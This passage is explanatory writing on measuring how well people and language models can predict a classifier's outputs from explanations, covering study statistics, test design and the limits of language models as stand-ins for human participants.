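Readers of the true summary were overconfident by 2 points (confidence minus accuracy), and readers of the wrong one by 26. Readers of the wrong summary would be the most dangerous users of the classifier, because they are often mistaken and rarely suspect it.

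The analysts should calculate one accuracy per person before comparing groups, since one person's 40 answers are not independent. If these accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 3 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the true summary runs from about 9 to 21 points. If the true and wrong summaries had led to equal accuracy, either people had ignored them or the photographs were a poor test of the difference. Because the test contains so many errors and rare cases, its accuracy figures don't estimate how well people would predict the classifier in everyday use.

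The analysts can test a real task by asking each participant to name a kind of photograph on which the classifier often fails, then collecting such photographs and checking the answer, as Johnson and colleagues did. Naming the jetties would show only that someone had read the page. It would be more impressive to work out that the classifier may miss boats whose hulls are behind a harbour wall. If the analysts had planted a shortcut, they would know one correct answer beforehand.

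### Language models in place of participants

Colin and colleagues paid only about $50 to evaluate one method on one task with people, but the cost adds up when comparing dozens of methods, so some researchers use language models instead. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The language model received a description of a text-classification task and, in some settings, example predictions or the concepts that mattered for each class. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts.

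Three language models ranked the methods for finding concepts similarly. All three put a non-negative factorisation like CRAFT's first and two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, near the bottom. Local explanations added nothing once the language model had global ones, which is encouraging for anyone writing a summary. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they say there is no proof that people would rank these methods the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also relies on earlier evidence when it uses a trained model in place of human readers.

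Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give strong reasons for doubt. They balanced the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, language models given only the task and the class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct predictions, they must also have reproduced more than 40% of its errors.

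The explanations changed people's answers little. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. People had the same average score, 0.712, with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

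Hiding the class names creates a different problem. If the label is "Class 0", an explanation that contains the word "surgeon" reveals what Class 0 is. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues built a baseline that only revealed the classes in this way, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a baseline and testing on many of the classifier's errors.

Language models are therefore better suited to preparing a human study than to replacing it. The analysts can give a model the 40-photograph test without the summary to find questions that can be answered without knowing anything about the classifier. They can also give it the test with the true summary and again with the wrong one. If the model's answers are the same both times, it is not using the summary, and its scores are no evidence of how much the summary would help people.
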